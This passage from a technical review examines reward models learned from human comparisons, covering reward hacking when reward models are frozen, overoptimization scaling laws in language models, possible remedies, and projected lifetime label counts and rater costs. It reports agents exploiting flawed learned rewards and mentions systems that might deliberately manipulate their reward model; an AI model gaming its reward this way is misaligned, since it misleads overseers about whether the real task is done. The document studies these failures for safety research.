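A new agent trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward model, even though a finished model should be easier to learn from than one that is still changing. The new agent did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the predicted reward climbed while the true score fell sharply.

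Part of the cause was bad timing in the learned rewards. The reward models usually matched the score well over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, and agents could exploit rewards that came at slightly the wrong moment. For example, if a reward model gives credit for approaching a key as well as for picking it up, an agent can earn more by approaching and retreating forever. (This example is hypothetical.)

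Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. When labels kept arriving, the score sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, especially if some labels were wrong, but the drop was temporary. Agents can evidently go without correction for a while, because even in the runs with continuing labels, the reward model stayed fixed for 100,000 steps at a time. In the runs with human raters, new answers came about every six hours, or every 1.2 million steps.

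These agents started from scratch, whereas a lifelong learner would keep its policy when human feedback stopped. It would start in situations that people had recently judged, so problems might take longer to appear. A new agent also needs guidance through the clumsy behavior that an experienced agent no longer shows, and a reward model can lose the ability to give that guidance.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, demonstrated this with the simulated robot HalfCheetah. They varied the total amount of practice between 1 million and 8 million steps without changing the number of synthetic comparisons. For each amount of practice, they trained ten reward models, then froze each one and used it to train five new agents. As practice increased, the original agents performed better but the new agents performed worse.

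This probably happened because the clips from the longer runs showed mostly good behavior, so the reward model had few examples of the transition from bad to good and guided new agents poorly. McKinney and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in small worlds with few states, so it may not be universal. Still, the effect means that an agent's good performance is weak evidence that its reward model has learned the goal. This would matter if a household robot got a new arm or a larger network years after its last feedback and had to relearn old skills.

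### The last 3,000 answers

In their normal Atari runs in 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels so that it would stay current as the agent changed. The agent's new behavior can be quite unlike its old behavior, and they wanted new labels to carry enough weight even when the total became large. A hundred new labels are 3.3 percent of 3,000 but only 0.1 percent of 100,000.

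The published labeling schedule can be used to estimate roughly what this rule discarded. With 5,500 labels, the set reached its limit after about 12 million of the 50 million steps. By the end, it had lost all 500 comparisons of the untrained agent and every comparison from about the first 8 million steps.

These old answers were still correct, since a clip in which the Pong player misses an easy ball is still worse than one in which it returns the ball. But they were less useful because the agent no longer played that way. Ibarz and colleagues kept every label and weighted old and new ones equally, and their agents still learned well, so there is no need to discard labels when there are only 6,800.

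Over a much longer run, a learner that kept every label with equal weight would respond more and more slowly to new answers, and one that kept only the latest 3,000 would eventually lose every example of the dangerous behavior that people had rejected early on. If the agent later drifted back toward that behavior, the reward model might no longer penalize it. Keeping a sample of old labels and giving extra weight to new ones might avoid both problems, but neither group tested this.

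Labels can also go out of date because people change their standards. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) examined ratings from people who watched agents learn in real time, and found that nearly identical behavior received very different ratings at different times. It suggests that people first reward an agent for trying and later expect results. Comparisons are less vulnerable to this than ratings, because a rater applies the same standard to both clips. But if an owner comes to care more about quiet than speed, old comparisons will teach the wrong preference.

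### Optimization pressure in language models

Researchers have measured the decline most precisely in language models, where they call it overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of a human rater. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimized a language model against each one while tracking the large model's score as the ground truth.

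They measured how far training had moved the language model with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if every answer is as likely as before and grows as the probabilities change. With d for the square root of this divergence, the true score under reinforcement learning followed

R = d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the reward model. At first the true score rises, and then the second term takes over and it falls, while the predicted score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

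The formula implies that the true score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times (a factor of e) the distance at which it peaked. Without any restraint, the distance d grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. If both patterns held for a lifelong learner whose true score peaked one month after feedback stopped, it would lose the whole gain about 2.7 months after feedback stopped. This is only an illustration, because the formula comes from short runs on language tasks.

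Reward models overoptimized less when they were larger or had more data. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. That threshold doesn't apply everywhere, since 700 comparisons were enough for the simulated robots of 2017.

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback. If people relabel and retrain the reward model k times at equally spaced distances, the final score rises by βd ln k. At the distance where a single reward model's gain would have fallen to zero, ten rounds would give about 6.3 times that model's peak gain. They derived this result but did not test it. It assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and it must fail for very large k.

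*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds the same pattern in methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, and fits the same curve to it. Correcting for answer length did not fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their mathematical model, the expected gain can't exceed

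σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the limit on the KL divergence, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that fit a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. With 5,500 comparisons and the most favorable value, p = 1, the limit is 4.3σ, and raising K above 9.3 can't increase it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.8σ.

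They checked this with 600 to 300,000 synthetic comparisons and reward models of three sizes. The best true score grew very slowly with M. For the smallest reward models, the square root of ln M explained 99.2 percent of the variation, ln M explained 99.0 percent, and a straight line in M explained 57 percent. The growth is clearly slow, but these results barely distinguish ln M from its square root. For the larger reward models with error-free labels, the square root fit significantly better.

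The theory may not apply well to robots because it treats the quality of each answer as independent of all the others, while a reward model for a robot generalizes between similar movements. It also assumes that the comparisons were chosen in advance, without any knowledge of the rewards, so it doesn't cover raters who follow an agent and correct its latest mistakes. It does describe what happens after feedback stops, when M is fixed. An agent that never stops training would eventually exceed any K that a fixed M can support. Aouad and colleagues expect long-running agents to make overoptimization worse, though their experiments included no such agents.

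### Training on after the raters leave

Pref-GUIDE is evidence that human feedback can sometimes stop safely. Ji and Chen used data from an earlier study, GUIDE, in which 50 people watched agents play three games and rated their behavior continuously. People gave feedback for 5 minutes in bowling and 10 minutes each in a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The agents then trained for another 15 minutes in bowling and 50 in the other games, with a reward model giving feedback in place of the person.

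GUIDE trained its reward model to predict the ratings directly. Pref-GUIDE instead turns the ratings into comparisons between moments in the same five-second window, since the person's standards have little time to change within it. Each window contains ten ratings, which give 45 pairs. If two ratings differ by less than 5 percent of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. In one version, each agent learns from one person's reward model. In the other, many people's reward models vote on each pair, and the average vote becomes the label for training a final reward model.

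The voting version beat GUIDE in all three games. In the treasure hunt and hide-and-seek, it also beat agents trained on a detailed reward written by experts. The single-person version beat GUIDE with the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, but with all 50 people it fell slightly behind in the treasure hunt.

The short feedback time is misleading for the voting version, because 50 people giving 10 minutes each add up to more than eight hours. While people were rating, the games also supplied a sparse reward, which a lifelong learner might lack, so human feedback was never the only source of information about the goal. Ji and Chen had no comparison group in which people kept rating, so the experiment can't show whether the agents did worse because the ratings stopped.

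The agents also trained without feedback for at most 50 minutes, while the Atari agents with frozen reward models went through about 930 hours of play. Both results are compatible with the overoptimization curve, which rises before it falls, so a reward model can be good enough for a limited amount of further training and still be unsafe to optimize forever.

### Remedies that need no new labels

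The most direct remedy is to stop training the policy soon after feedback ends, but this gives up lifelong learning. Some milder remedies have much the same effect. For example, developers of language models often penalize the model for moving away from its starting point. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, this penalty did not improve the true score at any given distance from the starting point. It only made training settle earlier, much as stopping it early would. They warn that this result may depend on the settings they used.

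For a lifelong learner, a penalty on distance from a fixed starting point would discourage useful new skills as well as reward hacking. One could instead measure distance from a recent policy, as the learning algorithm PPO already does. This slows change but doesn't limit the total, so many small steps can still take the agent far from anything a rater has seen. Still, Gao and colleagues found less overoptimization with PPO's built-in restraint than with the explicit penalty, and they don't know why.

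The restrained policy in STAR favors actions the agent has already tried. This prevents the agent from overestimating the value of unfamiliar actions, but it can't correct a reward model that overrates something the agent does every day.

Another approach is to penalize uncertainty about the reward by reversing the sign of RUNE's exploration bonus:

r = m − λσ

As in RUNE's formula, m and σ are the average and standard deviation of several reward models' estimates, and λ sets the size of the penalty. With a λ of 1, estimates of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 give a reward of 0.26 instead of their average, 0.5. The reversal makes sense because exploring uncertain behavior is useful only if someone will judge it.

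Averaging several reward models can also help, because their mistakes partly cancel. McKinney and colleagues tested this in a small world with two rooms, where the agent's task was to stay in the inner one. Raters had seen little of the outer room, and single reward models sometimes gave parts of it very high rewards. When new agents were trained on a single model, almost as many did substantially worse than the original agents as did better. When they were trained on the average of five models, all of them did at least as well as the original.

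There is less reason to expect this in harder tasks. Christiano and colleagues normally averaged three reward models, and apparently did so in the test that produced the endless Pong volleys. All three had learned from the same early clips, so they lacked the same information. Ibarz and colleagues used only one reward model, so the failures in their experiments don't show whether several would have helped. For language models, Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

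A reward written by hand could provide a more sensible default where people have given no feedback. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues start with such a reward and train a network to correct it, using comparisons between the current agent and a trusted reference policy. Training keeps the correction small where the original reward ranked behaviors as the rater did. Where the rankings differed, training favors lowering the reward of the rejected behavior over raising that of the preferred one. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or beat every method it was compared with, including the one Cao and colleagues used to teach a robot arm to press a button. But it needs comparisons to find the original reward's mistakes. Training controls the correction only for behavior that someone has compared, so on unfamiliar behavior the correction can be as wrong as any other network's prediction.

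Any fixed safeguard may also weaken as the agent becomes more capable. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that more capable agents sometimes scored higher on a flawed, hand-written reward while doing worse on the true one. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model did not overoptimize more than a smaller one, but they tested only two sizes. They also warn that their formulas could fail for a system able to manipulate its reward model deliberately, which the models they tested could not do.

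Uncertainty penalties seem the most useful of these remedies for a lifelong learner, because they still let it improve at familiar tasks. But they also make the agent avoid unfamiliar behavior, even when that behavior would be better. A robot that moved to a new house might be uncertain about nearly everything there and do very little. The system could use the same disagreement between reward models to decide when to call a rater back, but, like disagreement sampling, this would miss errors that all the models share.

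## How the number of comparisons grows over a lifetime of learning

A lifelong learner needs people to keep making comparisons, because its reward model can become unreliable without them. The lifetime total depends on how often they are needed. For an agent that runs for 27 years and learns a new task every day, the total is about 17,000 comparisons if people are needed less and less often as its behavior settles, 7 million if each new task requires a fixed number, and 1.4 million if the number grows in proportion to the agent's activity. These totals are calculated from the results of short experiments, not measured.

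### Comparisons needed to learn a fixed goal

Theory gives the most favorable answer, which is that the number of comparisons need not grow with experience at all. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues proved this for a simpler version of their experimental-design method. The reward is again a weighted sum of known features, here d of them, with weights that never change, and raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula. With high probability, the agent then finds a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible after roughly

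N = κd³ / ε²

comparisons, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The formula comes from a limit on the agent's shortfall after N comparisons, which is about √(κd³/N). Setting the shortfall equal to ε and solving for N gives the result.

Doubling the number of features multiplies the comparisons needed by eight, and halving the acceptable shortfall multiplies them by four. Halving the margin of error in an opinion poll likewise takes four times as many people.

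The factor κ depends on g, the largest possible difference in total reward between two runs:

κ = e^g + 2 + e^(−g)

This is about 5 for a difference of 1, 22 for a difference of 3, and 22,000 for a difference of 10. If one run is far better, raters pick it almost every time, so their answers give little information about how much better it is. Raters in this theory compare whole runs, so g can be large when the agent has to account for distant consequences.

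The formula is more useful for estimating how the number of comparisons grows than for predicting how many will be needed. With 10 features, κ = 5 and ε = 0.1, it gives 500,000 comparisons, while the simulated robots of 2017 needed at most 700. The guarantee has to hold for the hardest problem that fits the assumptions, and the constants left out of the formula could also change the number a great deal.

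*How to Query Human Feedback Efficiently in RL?*, by Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, proves a similar bound with d² in place of d³. But this bound grows with the square of κ and at least the fourth power of the length of a run, so it isn't always smaller.

Neither bound includes the length of the agent's life. If the goal and the acceptable shortfall stay fixed, one set of human comparisons can in principle be enough. A lifelong learner needs more comparisons if new situations add features, people demand higher accuracy, or their preferences change. For example, going from 10 relevant features to 20 would multiply the first bound by eight.

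### Lower bounds and close decisions

The number of comparisons needed can grow without limit if the agent has to keep getting closer to perfect. Researchers measure how far it falls short with regret, the total reward it loses over its life by behaving imperfectly. If regret after T rounds of experience is about √T, the average loss per round is about 1/√T, which falls from 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.001 after a million.

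Schlaginhaufen and colleagues cite a 2023 result by Sekhari and colleagues showing that, in the worst case, any method that keeps regret near √T over T rounds needs a number of comparisons proportional to T. People would then have to make comparisons at a constant rate for as long as the agent runs.

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, found a condition under which people can stop comparing actions. In their setting, the agent sees a situation, considers two actions, and asks a rater which is better only if earlier answers leave enough uncertainty about that pair. *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (2023) also uses this rule, and claims a nearly optimal balance between regret and the number of questions.

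Ji and his coauthors prove that the agent needs about d²/Δ² comparisons, however many rounds it goes through. Here Δ is the smallest difference in reward between the best action and any worse one, across all situations. With 10 features and a smallest difference of 0.1, the formula gives 10,000 comparisons. With a difference of 0.01, it gives a million. (Both figures again leave out constants and logarithmic factors.)

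This is consistent with the worst-case result because the smallest difference, Δ, can be tiny. If Δ is 1/√T, then d²/Δ² becomes d²T, which is again proportional to experience.

A lifelong learner can't rely on a large Δ. Δ is a minimum, so new kinds of situations can lower it but never raise it, and a household robot would often face choices between nearly equal ways of doing something. But when two ways of loading a dishwasher are almost equally good, choosing the worse one does little harm. An agent that tolerates small losses could avoid asking about such choices, so the number of comparisons may depend more on the accuracy people demand than on how long the agent lives.

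Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version of their method on a language model with 7 billion parameters, using a fixed dataset of about 62,000 preferences. The method used about half the labels and replaced the rest with the model's own predictions, and the result was slightly better than training on all the labels. Because the dataset was fixed, the test doesn't show whether the method would eventually stop needing new labels.

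### Preferences that drift or disagree

All these bounds assume that every answer comes from the same unchanging goal. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (Shi, Liang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this assumption. In each of K episodes, M raters compare the agent's behavior with that of a fixed reference policy. Each rater's chance of preferring the agent may differ from an ideal rater's, but these differences can add up to at most ω per rater over all the episodes.

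They prove that no method can guarantee regret much below the larger of

√(K/M) and ω

and they give an algorithm that comes close to the sum of the two. Here regret is the total loss in the chance that an ideal rater would prefer the agent to the reference policy. The first term comes from random errors and shrinks as more people rate each episode. The second comes from consistent departures from the goal, and more raters do nothing to reduce it.

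Suppose each rater's chance is off by one percentage point per episode on average. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Episodes | Raters | Regret from random errors | Regret from departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 4 | 500 | 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 10,000 |

Over a million episodes, the loss from random errors becomes negligible, but the loss from departures stays at one percentage point per episode. If raters keep departing from the goal at a constant rate, no number of comparisons can guarantee that the average loss approaches zero. Feedback can still be useful, though, because a loss of one point may be acceptable.

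Departures can do far more damage if the system treats every answer as an unbiased report of the goal. Shi and colleagues construct a case where such a system's regret is about ω√K, up to a maximum of K. With 10,000 episodes (K), four raters and a total departure of 10 (ω), the limit on their algorithm's regret would be about 60, compared with a regret of about 1,000 for the simpler system. Their algorithm avoids much of this regret by giving less weight to answers about behavior it is still unsure of.

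The theory assumes an ideal rater who never changes their mind. In practice, each time an owner's goal changes, the agent has to learn the new one from more comparisons. For example, an owner who changed goals once a month and had to provide 700 comparisons each time would make 8,400 a year. Small changes might require far fewer, because the reward model could start from what it had already learned.

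### Growth with the logarithm of experience

The Atari labeling schedule of 2017 is the basis for the lowest projection. After the first 500 comparisons, Christiano and colleagues made the rate of new questions roughly proportional to

5 million / (T + 5 million)

where T is the amount of training so far. Adding up the questions gives a total of

L(T) = 500 + c ln(1 + T / 5 million)

The standard run had 5,000 comparisons over 50 million steps, after an initial 500, so c is 5,000 / ln 11, or about 2,085. For a run 1,000 times longer, the logarithm rises from 2.4 to 9.2, and the total number of comparisons rises from 5,500 to about 19,700.

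The published schedule leaves one ambiguity. It measures T in "frames", but the paper gives the length of the runs in "timesteps", and the agent took one step for every four frames of the game. If T really counts frames, then 50 million steps are 200 million frames, c is about 1,346, and the longer run needs about 14,800 comparisons. Both versions are shown below, with the time the agent would take at the game's normal speed:

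| Steps | Time at normal speed | Comparisons if T counts steps | Comparisons if T counts frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 39 days | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| 500 million | 1.1 years | 10,100 | 8,600 |
| 5 billion | 11 years | 14,900 | 11,700 |
| 50 billion | 106 years | 19,700 | 14,800 |

On the first reading, each tenfold increase in experience adds about 4,800 comparisons. A century of experience would then require fewer than four times as many comparisons as the first 39 days.

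The schedule would also leave the agent almost unsupervised by the end of the longest run, when people would answer one question every 24 million steps, or about every 18 days. They would answer two questions during the last 50 million steps, compared with 5,500 during the first 50 million. In the tests with frozen reward models, 50 million steps of training were enough for reward hacking in three games.

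The 2017 rule of keeping only the latest 3,000 answers would no longer keep the reward model current, because after 106 years on this schedule those answers would go back about 80 years.

The projection is reasonable only if new situations become rarer in proportion to the agent's experience. Christiano and colleagues didn't measure how many comparisons the agent needed at each stage, and human raters followed the schedule only approximately. The robot experiments used a similar schedule, but collected a quarter of the comparisons at the start and used 2 million in place of 5 million.

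Some theory does support logarithmic growth. In the experimental-design method of Schlaginhaufen and colleagues, the system holds a labeling session only after the agent's new behavior has increased a measure of information by a chosen factor. With a fixed set of features, that measure grows increasingly slowly, so the number of sessions grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, T. In a hypothetical example with 10 features, where the measure must double before each session and the remaining constants equal 1, a thousand rounds allow at most 67 sessions and a million rounds at most 166.

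This limits only the number of sessions. Each session can include more comparisons as the agent collects more behavior between sessions, so in the worst case the total number of comparisons could still grow in proportion to experience.

In the *B-Pref* tests, a falling rate had no large advantage over a constant one, so there is no particular reason from those tests to prefer the 2017 schedule. Lee and colleagues suggest trying a schedule that adapts to the agent's progress instead of following a fixed rule.

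Both schedules use the same number of comparisons in a single short run, so such a run can't show which would be adequate for a lifetime. If people kept making 5,000 comparisons per 50 million steps after the first 500 comparisons, they would make about 5 million over 50 billion steps, 250 times as many as with the falling rate. The 2017 agents that got all their comparisons at the start did poorly, so the rate can fall too fast, but that experiment doesn't show how slowly it has to fall.

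### A fixed cost for each new task

The second projection depends on how many tasks the agent learns. Christiano and colleagues used 700 comparisons for each simulated robot. If each new task takes that many, 10,000 tasks would take 7 million comparisons. An agent that learned one new task a day would reach 10,000 tasks in about 27 years.

Hejna and Sadigh reported that pretraining a reward model on earlier tasks reduced the number of comparisons 20-fold, but they measured this against PEBBLE's budgets, which were much larger than 700 per task. The same reduction here would bring the total down to 350,000, or 35 per task. Their own robot-arm tasks took about 820 comparisons each on average, so 10,000 of them would take 8.2 million, more than the 7 million projected without any saving.

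The 350,000 comparisons also don't include the 1.5 million used for pretraining on the earlier tasks. If people had to provide those too, the total would be 1.85 million.

A cost that stays the same for every task is probably too pessimistic if the tasks are alike. A robot that has learned to open 500 kinds of drawer should need little help with the next one. The total depends heavily on how quickly the cost falls, as this calculation for 10,000 tasks shows:

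| Cost of the nth task | Cost of the last task | Total comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 700 | 7,000,000 |
| 700 / √n | 7 | 139,000 |
| 700 / n | 0.07 | 6,900 |

In the last row, the agent would learn nearly all its later tasks without any comparisons, and the total would grow with the logarithm of the number of tasks. That is plausible for slightly different drawers but not for tasks that require new judgments, such as how to behave around a visitor who is afraid of the robot.

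Some theory supports the idea that a learner needs fewer new comparisons over time. *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent with a set of old comparisons does better when it starts asking new questions. The benefit depends on the number of old comparisons and the rater's competence, and it is larger if the agent knows how competent the rater was. However, the old and new comparisons in the theory concern the same reward, so the result supports keeping old labels for the same goal more than transferring them to a new one.

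In the method of Zhan and colleagues, the agent first explores without feedback and records pairs of runs that differ in as many features as possible. People then compare the runs in each pair, and the system learns the reward from their answers. The same recordings can serve any task whose reward depends on the same features, but each task still needs its own answers. To save viewing time, a rater could watch a pair once and judge it for several tasks.

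This method also collects all the comparisons before the agent learns the task, which worked badly in the 2017 experiments. The early Atari clips in those experiments showed whatever an unskilled player happened to do, while Zhan and colleagues assume the features are known and deliberately cover them. But a robot's designers could not list every feature that might matter over decades.

The projection also depends on what counts as a task. Opening a drawer and opening a cupboard could be one task or two, and depending on such choices, the same lifetime could contain 1,000 tasks or 10,000. Christiano and colleagues counted a whole Atari game as one task and used 5,500 comparisons for it. At that rate, 10,000 tasks would take 55 million comparisons.

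### A fixed share of experience

In the third projection, people keep judging the same share of what the agent does. An Atari agent received 5,500 comparisons for about 926 hours of play. At that rate, an agent running in real time for a year would need about 52,000 comparisons, or one every ten minutes, day and night.

The projection is based on the agent's experience rather than calendar time, so a faster agent would need more comparisons per day. The 2017 training runs took about a day each, so the agent played nearly 40 times faster than normal. At that speed, the same share would require 5,500 comparisons a day, or 2 million a year.

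The average rate over the run also overstates how often the agent received comparisons once it was skilled, because so many came early. If T counts steps, the rate had fallen to about two comparisons per hour of play by the end, compared with an average of six. Maintaining that final rate would take about 18,000 comparisons a year for an agent running in real time.

This projection fits an agent that meets new situations at a constant rate, or whose raters keep changing their minds. It also fits the worst-case lower bound, which requires comparisons in proportion to experience. It is probably far too high for an agent that repeats familiar work. A robot that folds the same towels every day produces many hours of experience that differ little from what people have already judged.

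The failures after feedback stopped show that an agent can need continuing supervision even when its task stays the same, but not that the amount it needs grows in proportion to its experience, because the agents in those experiments got either regular feedback or none. Infrequent checks at a constant rate might have prevented the failures, and so might checks that became less frequent over time.

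For a like-for-like comparison, the table below applies each assumption to one agent that runs in real time for 10,000 days and learns one new task a day:

| Assumption | Comparisons in 10,000 days |
|---|---|
| Questions follow the 2017 schedule, with T in steps | 17,000 |
| Questions follow the 2017 schedule, with T in frames | 13,000 |
| Each new task takes 700 | 7 million |
| Each new task takes 35 | 350,000 |
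| Questions cover a fixed share of experience | 1.4 million |

The highest total is more than 500 times the lowest, so the choice of assumption changes the total more than most of the reductions researchers have reported. A real agent might also need all three kinds of comparisons, some to learn a general goal, some for each new task, and some to check for drift. The largest of the three would then make up most of the total.

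### One reward model for many agents

If many agents used the same reward model, an answer about one agent's behavior could correct all of them. How many comparisons this would save depends on which projection is right.

If 1,000 agents each ran for a year with separate reward models and the 2017 schedule, each would need about 10,000 comparisons, or 10 million in total. If they shared one reward model and the schedule applied to their combined experience, they would need about 24,400 in total, or 24 per agent. The smaller total would be enough only if the agents' lives were so alike that the thousandth agent encountered hardly any new situations.

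If each task needs a fixed number of comparisons, sharing them helps as long as the agents learn the same tasks. For example, 1,000 agents could split the 7 million comparisons for 10,000 tasks, at 7,000 each. Sharing would save nothing if every agent had its own tasks. It would also save nothing if people had to judge a fixed fraction of the agents' combined experience, because 1,000 agents would still need 52 million comparisons a year.

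Differences between owners limit the savings further. One family may want a robot to work quickly, while another wants it to be quiet. A shared reward model trained on everyone's answers could learn a compromise that suits neither, and in the theory of Shi and colleagues, adding raters would not correct the mismatch with each family's goal. If 1,000 families each had to provide 700 comparisons to adapt the model, the total would rise by 700,000.

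Ji and Chen found that combining many people's feedback produced better agents than using one person's, which is encouraging for a shared reward model. But everyone in their study judged the same three games with the same goals, so the experiment didn't test how well the approach works when people want different things.

Sharing a reward model also spreads its mistakes. If the model overrates a dangerous behavior, every agent trained on it may learn that behavior, and 1,000 agents are more likely to discover it than one. But a single correction can reach all of them. A shared reward model could therefore justify more checking than a model used by one robot, while still requiring much less checking per robot.

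### Experiments that could separate the projections

The experiments on reusing reward knowledge don't show whether the number of comparisons needed per task falls over a lifetime. Hejna and Sadigh tested six new robot-arm tasks, but each test started from the same pretrained reward model, so nothing learned from one new task carried over to the next.

The evidence on whether agents need continued feedback also covers too short a period. Ji and Chen's agents trained for less than an hour after people stopped giving feedback. An agent that runs for years might need more feedback even if those agents did not.

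A more useful experiment would give one agent a long sequence of tasks and let it keep its reward model throughout. For each task, people would compare examples of behavior until the agent reached a fixed score on the true reward. If the number of comparisons stayed level from task to task, that would support the view that each new task needs a fixed number. If it fell steadily, the total would grow more slowly than the number of tasks. Repeating the experiment with the tasks in different orders would show whether later tasks needed fewer comparisons because of the agent's experience or because they were easier.

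A second group of agents would keep practicing old tasks without learning new ones. Researchers could vary the rate of human comparisons and find the lowest rate that kept the true score from falling. If that rate stayed constant as the agents gained experience, the total number of comparisons would grow in proportion to experience. If the rate were inversely proportional to experience, the total would grow with the logarithm of experience, as in the 2017 schedule.

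Synthetic labels would make such long experiments practical, since a program can label millions of comparisons. To test for drift, researchers could change the program's true reward partway through and count the comparisons the learner needs to regain its old score. Human raters would still have to take part in some runs, because the programmed change would be another assumption about how people's preferences change.

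## Rater hours, cost and working conditions

Teaching an agent one Atari game from human comparisons cost about $60 in 2017. Christiano and colleagues priced five hours of rating at $36, using the US minimum wage, and a day of computing at about $25. Because the two costs were close, they concluded that reducing the amount of feedback further was already bringing diminishing returns.

Raters now cost more. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on pay, gives $12 to $25 an hour for simple tasks and an average of $31 for AI trainers overall. The average comes from job-site data compiled by Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI models. Five hours of rating would cost $60 to $125 at the simple-task rates and $155 at the average.

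The computing has probably become cheaper, because the 2017 machine had a single graphics processor of a type released in 2014. If it would cost at most $25 today, the labels cost at least two to six times as much as the computing, and saving labels is worth more than it was in 2017. Computing could cost more than labels for an agent built on a large AI model, which might need far more of it.

Clients also pay more than the raters receive. According to Dagens PS, Mercor pays out over $4 million a day, or about $1.5 billion a year, and its gross revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. That suggests a markup of roughly a third.

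### Hours and wages for the three projections

At 5,500 comparisons in five hours, a rater makes 1,100 an hour, or one every 3.3 seconds. The table applies this pace to the projected label counts and treats 1,800 hours as a full-time year. The costs include only wages.

| Projection | Comparisons | Hours | Full-time years | Wages at $12 to $25 an hour | Wages at $31 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
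| 2017 schedule, 106 years of experience | 19,700 | 18 | 0.01 | $210 to $450 | $560 |
| 10,000 tasks at 700 each | 7 million | 6,400 | 3.5 | $76,000 to $159,000 | $197,000 |
| 10,000 tasks at 35 each | 350,000 | 320 | 0.18 | $3,800 to $8,000 | $9,900 |
| Fixed share of experience, one year | 52,000 | 47 | 0.03 | $570 to $1,200 | $1,500 |

None of these sums is large for a company with one valuable agent. A family with a household robot that learns one task a day would spend 38 minutes a day rating it for 27 years under the second row, or about eight minutes a day under the fixed share.

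The number of agents matters more. If a million robots each needed 47 hours of rating a year and could not share the raters' answers, the work would take about 26,000 full-time raters. An agent that practiced 40 times faster than real time, as the Atari agents did, would need five hours of rating a day, a full-time job for one person.

Doubling the task counts to allow for human error would bring the second row to about 12,700 hours.

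### When a judgment takes minutes

A rater can decide in 3.3 seconds only if the clips last a second or two. If each comparison had two ten-minute clips, 5,500 comparisons would take about 1,830 hours, slightly more than a year of full-time work. If 20 times fewer comparisons were needed, the remaining 275 would still take 92 hours, 18 times as long as 5,500 comparisons of short clips.

Judgments this slow are already common for language models. In *WebGPT* (2021), which trained a model to answer questions by searching the web, contractors took about ten minutes per comparison. *Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese reward models, employed 29 professional annotators, who could look up facts as they worked. Each compared about 40 sets of three answers in an eight-hour day, or one set every 12 minutes.

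The table shows what 5,500 judgments would cost at these speeds. It uses Mercor's average pay of $111 an hour for experts.

| Type of judgment | Time each | Hours for 5,500 | Wages at $31 an hour | Wages at $111 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two short Atari clips | 3.3 seconds | 5 | $155 | $555 |
| Two researched answers (*WebGPT*) | 10 minutes | 920 | $28,000 | $102,000 |
| Three Chinese answers (*Cheems*) | 12 minutes | 1,100 | $34,000 | $122,000 |
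| Two ten-minute clips | 20 minutes | 1,830 | $57,000 | $203,000 |

Raters may also have to try out what an agent has made. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 comparisons of websites built by AI models, each from a user who had spent between one and ten minutes with the results. That adds up to between about 110 and 1,140 hours. The researchers discarded comparisons that took less than one minute or more than ten, so these figures don't show how long people usually take.

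A lifelong learner would probably need both fast and slow judgments. A person can see in seconds whether a robot has dropped a plate, but may need much longer to judge whether it has organized a kitchen well. The slow judgments would account for most of the cost even if they were rare. Fifteen slow judgments at 20 minutes each take as long as 5,500 fast ones.

### What language models have needed

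The best large-scale record of human feedback comes from language models, because no robot has learned from people for years in an open-ended setting. Raters read a request and two answers, then choose the better one.

*Llama 2* (2023), which describes a chatbot from Meta, reports 1,418,091 comparisons by raters, the largest count in any research paper cited here. That is about 260 times as many as Christiano and colleagues used for an Atari game. The table below includes the sizes of several earlier collections, taken from the same paper, along with newer ones.

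| Collection | Year | Human comparisons | What people compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Summarize | 2020 | 176,625 | Summaries |
| WebGPT | 2021 | 13,333 | Researched answers |
| Anthropic Helpful and Harmless | 2022 | 166,353 | Chatbot answers |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1,418,091 | Chatbot answers |
| HelpSteer3 | 2025 | 40,476 pairs, several raters each | General, science, code and multilingual answers |
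| Community Alignment | 2025 | 233,319 | Everyday answers reflecting different values |
| Arena | June 2026 | Over 82 million votes | Answers from competing models |

Meta's raters wrote a request, compared answers from two versions of the model, and said how strongly they preferred one. The paper doesn't report how long this took. If each comparison took three minutes, including writing the request, the whole collection would have taken about 71,000 hours, or 39 years of full-time work.

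Meta's raters worked in 14 weekly batches, averaging about 100,000 comparisons per batch. The chatbot's answers changed as it improved, and *Llama 2* notes that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy on answers unlike those it has seen. Meta therefore collected comparisons of the latest version's answers before each new round of training. The Atari agents needed fresh labels for the same reason.

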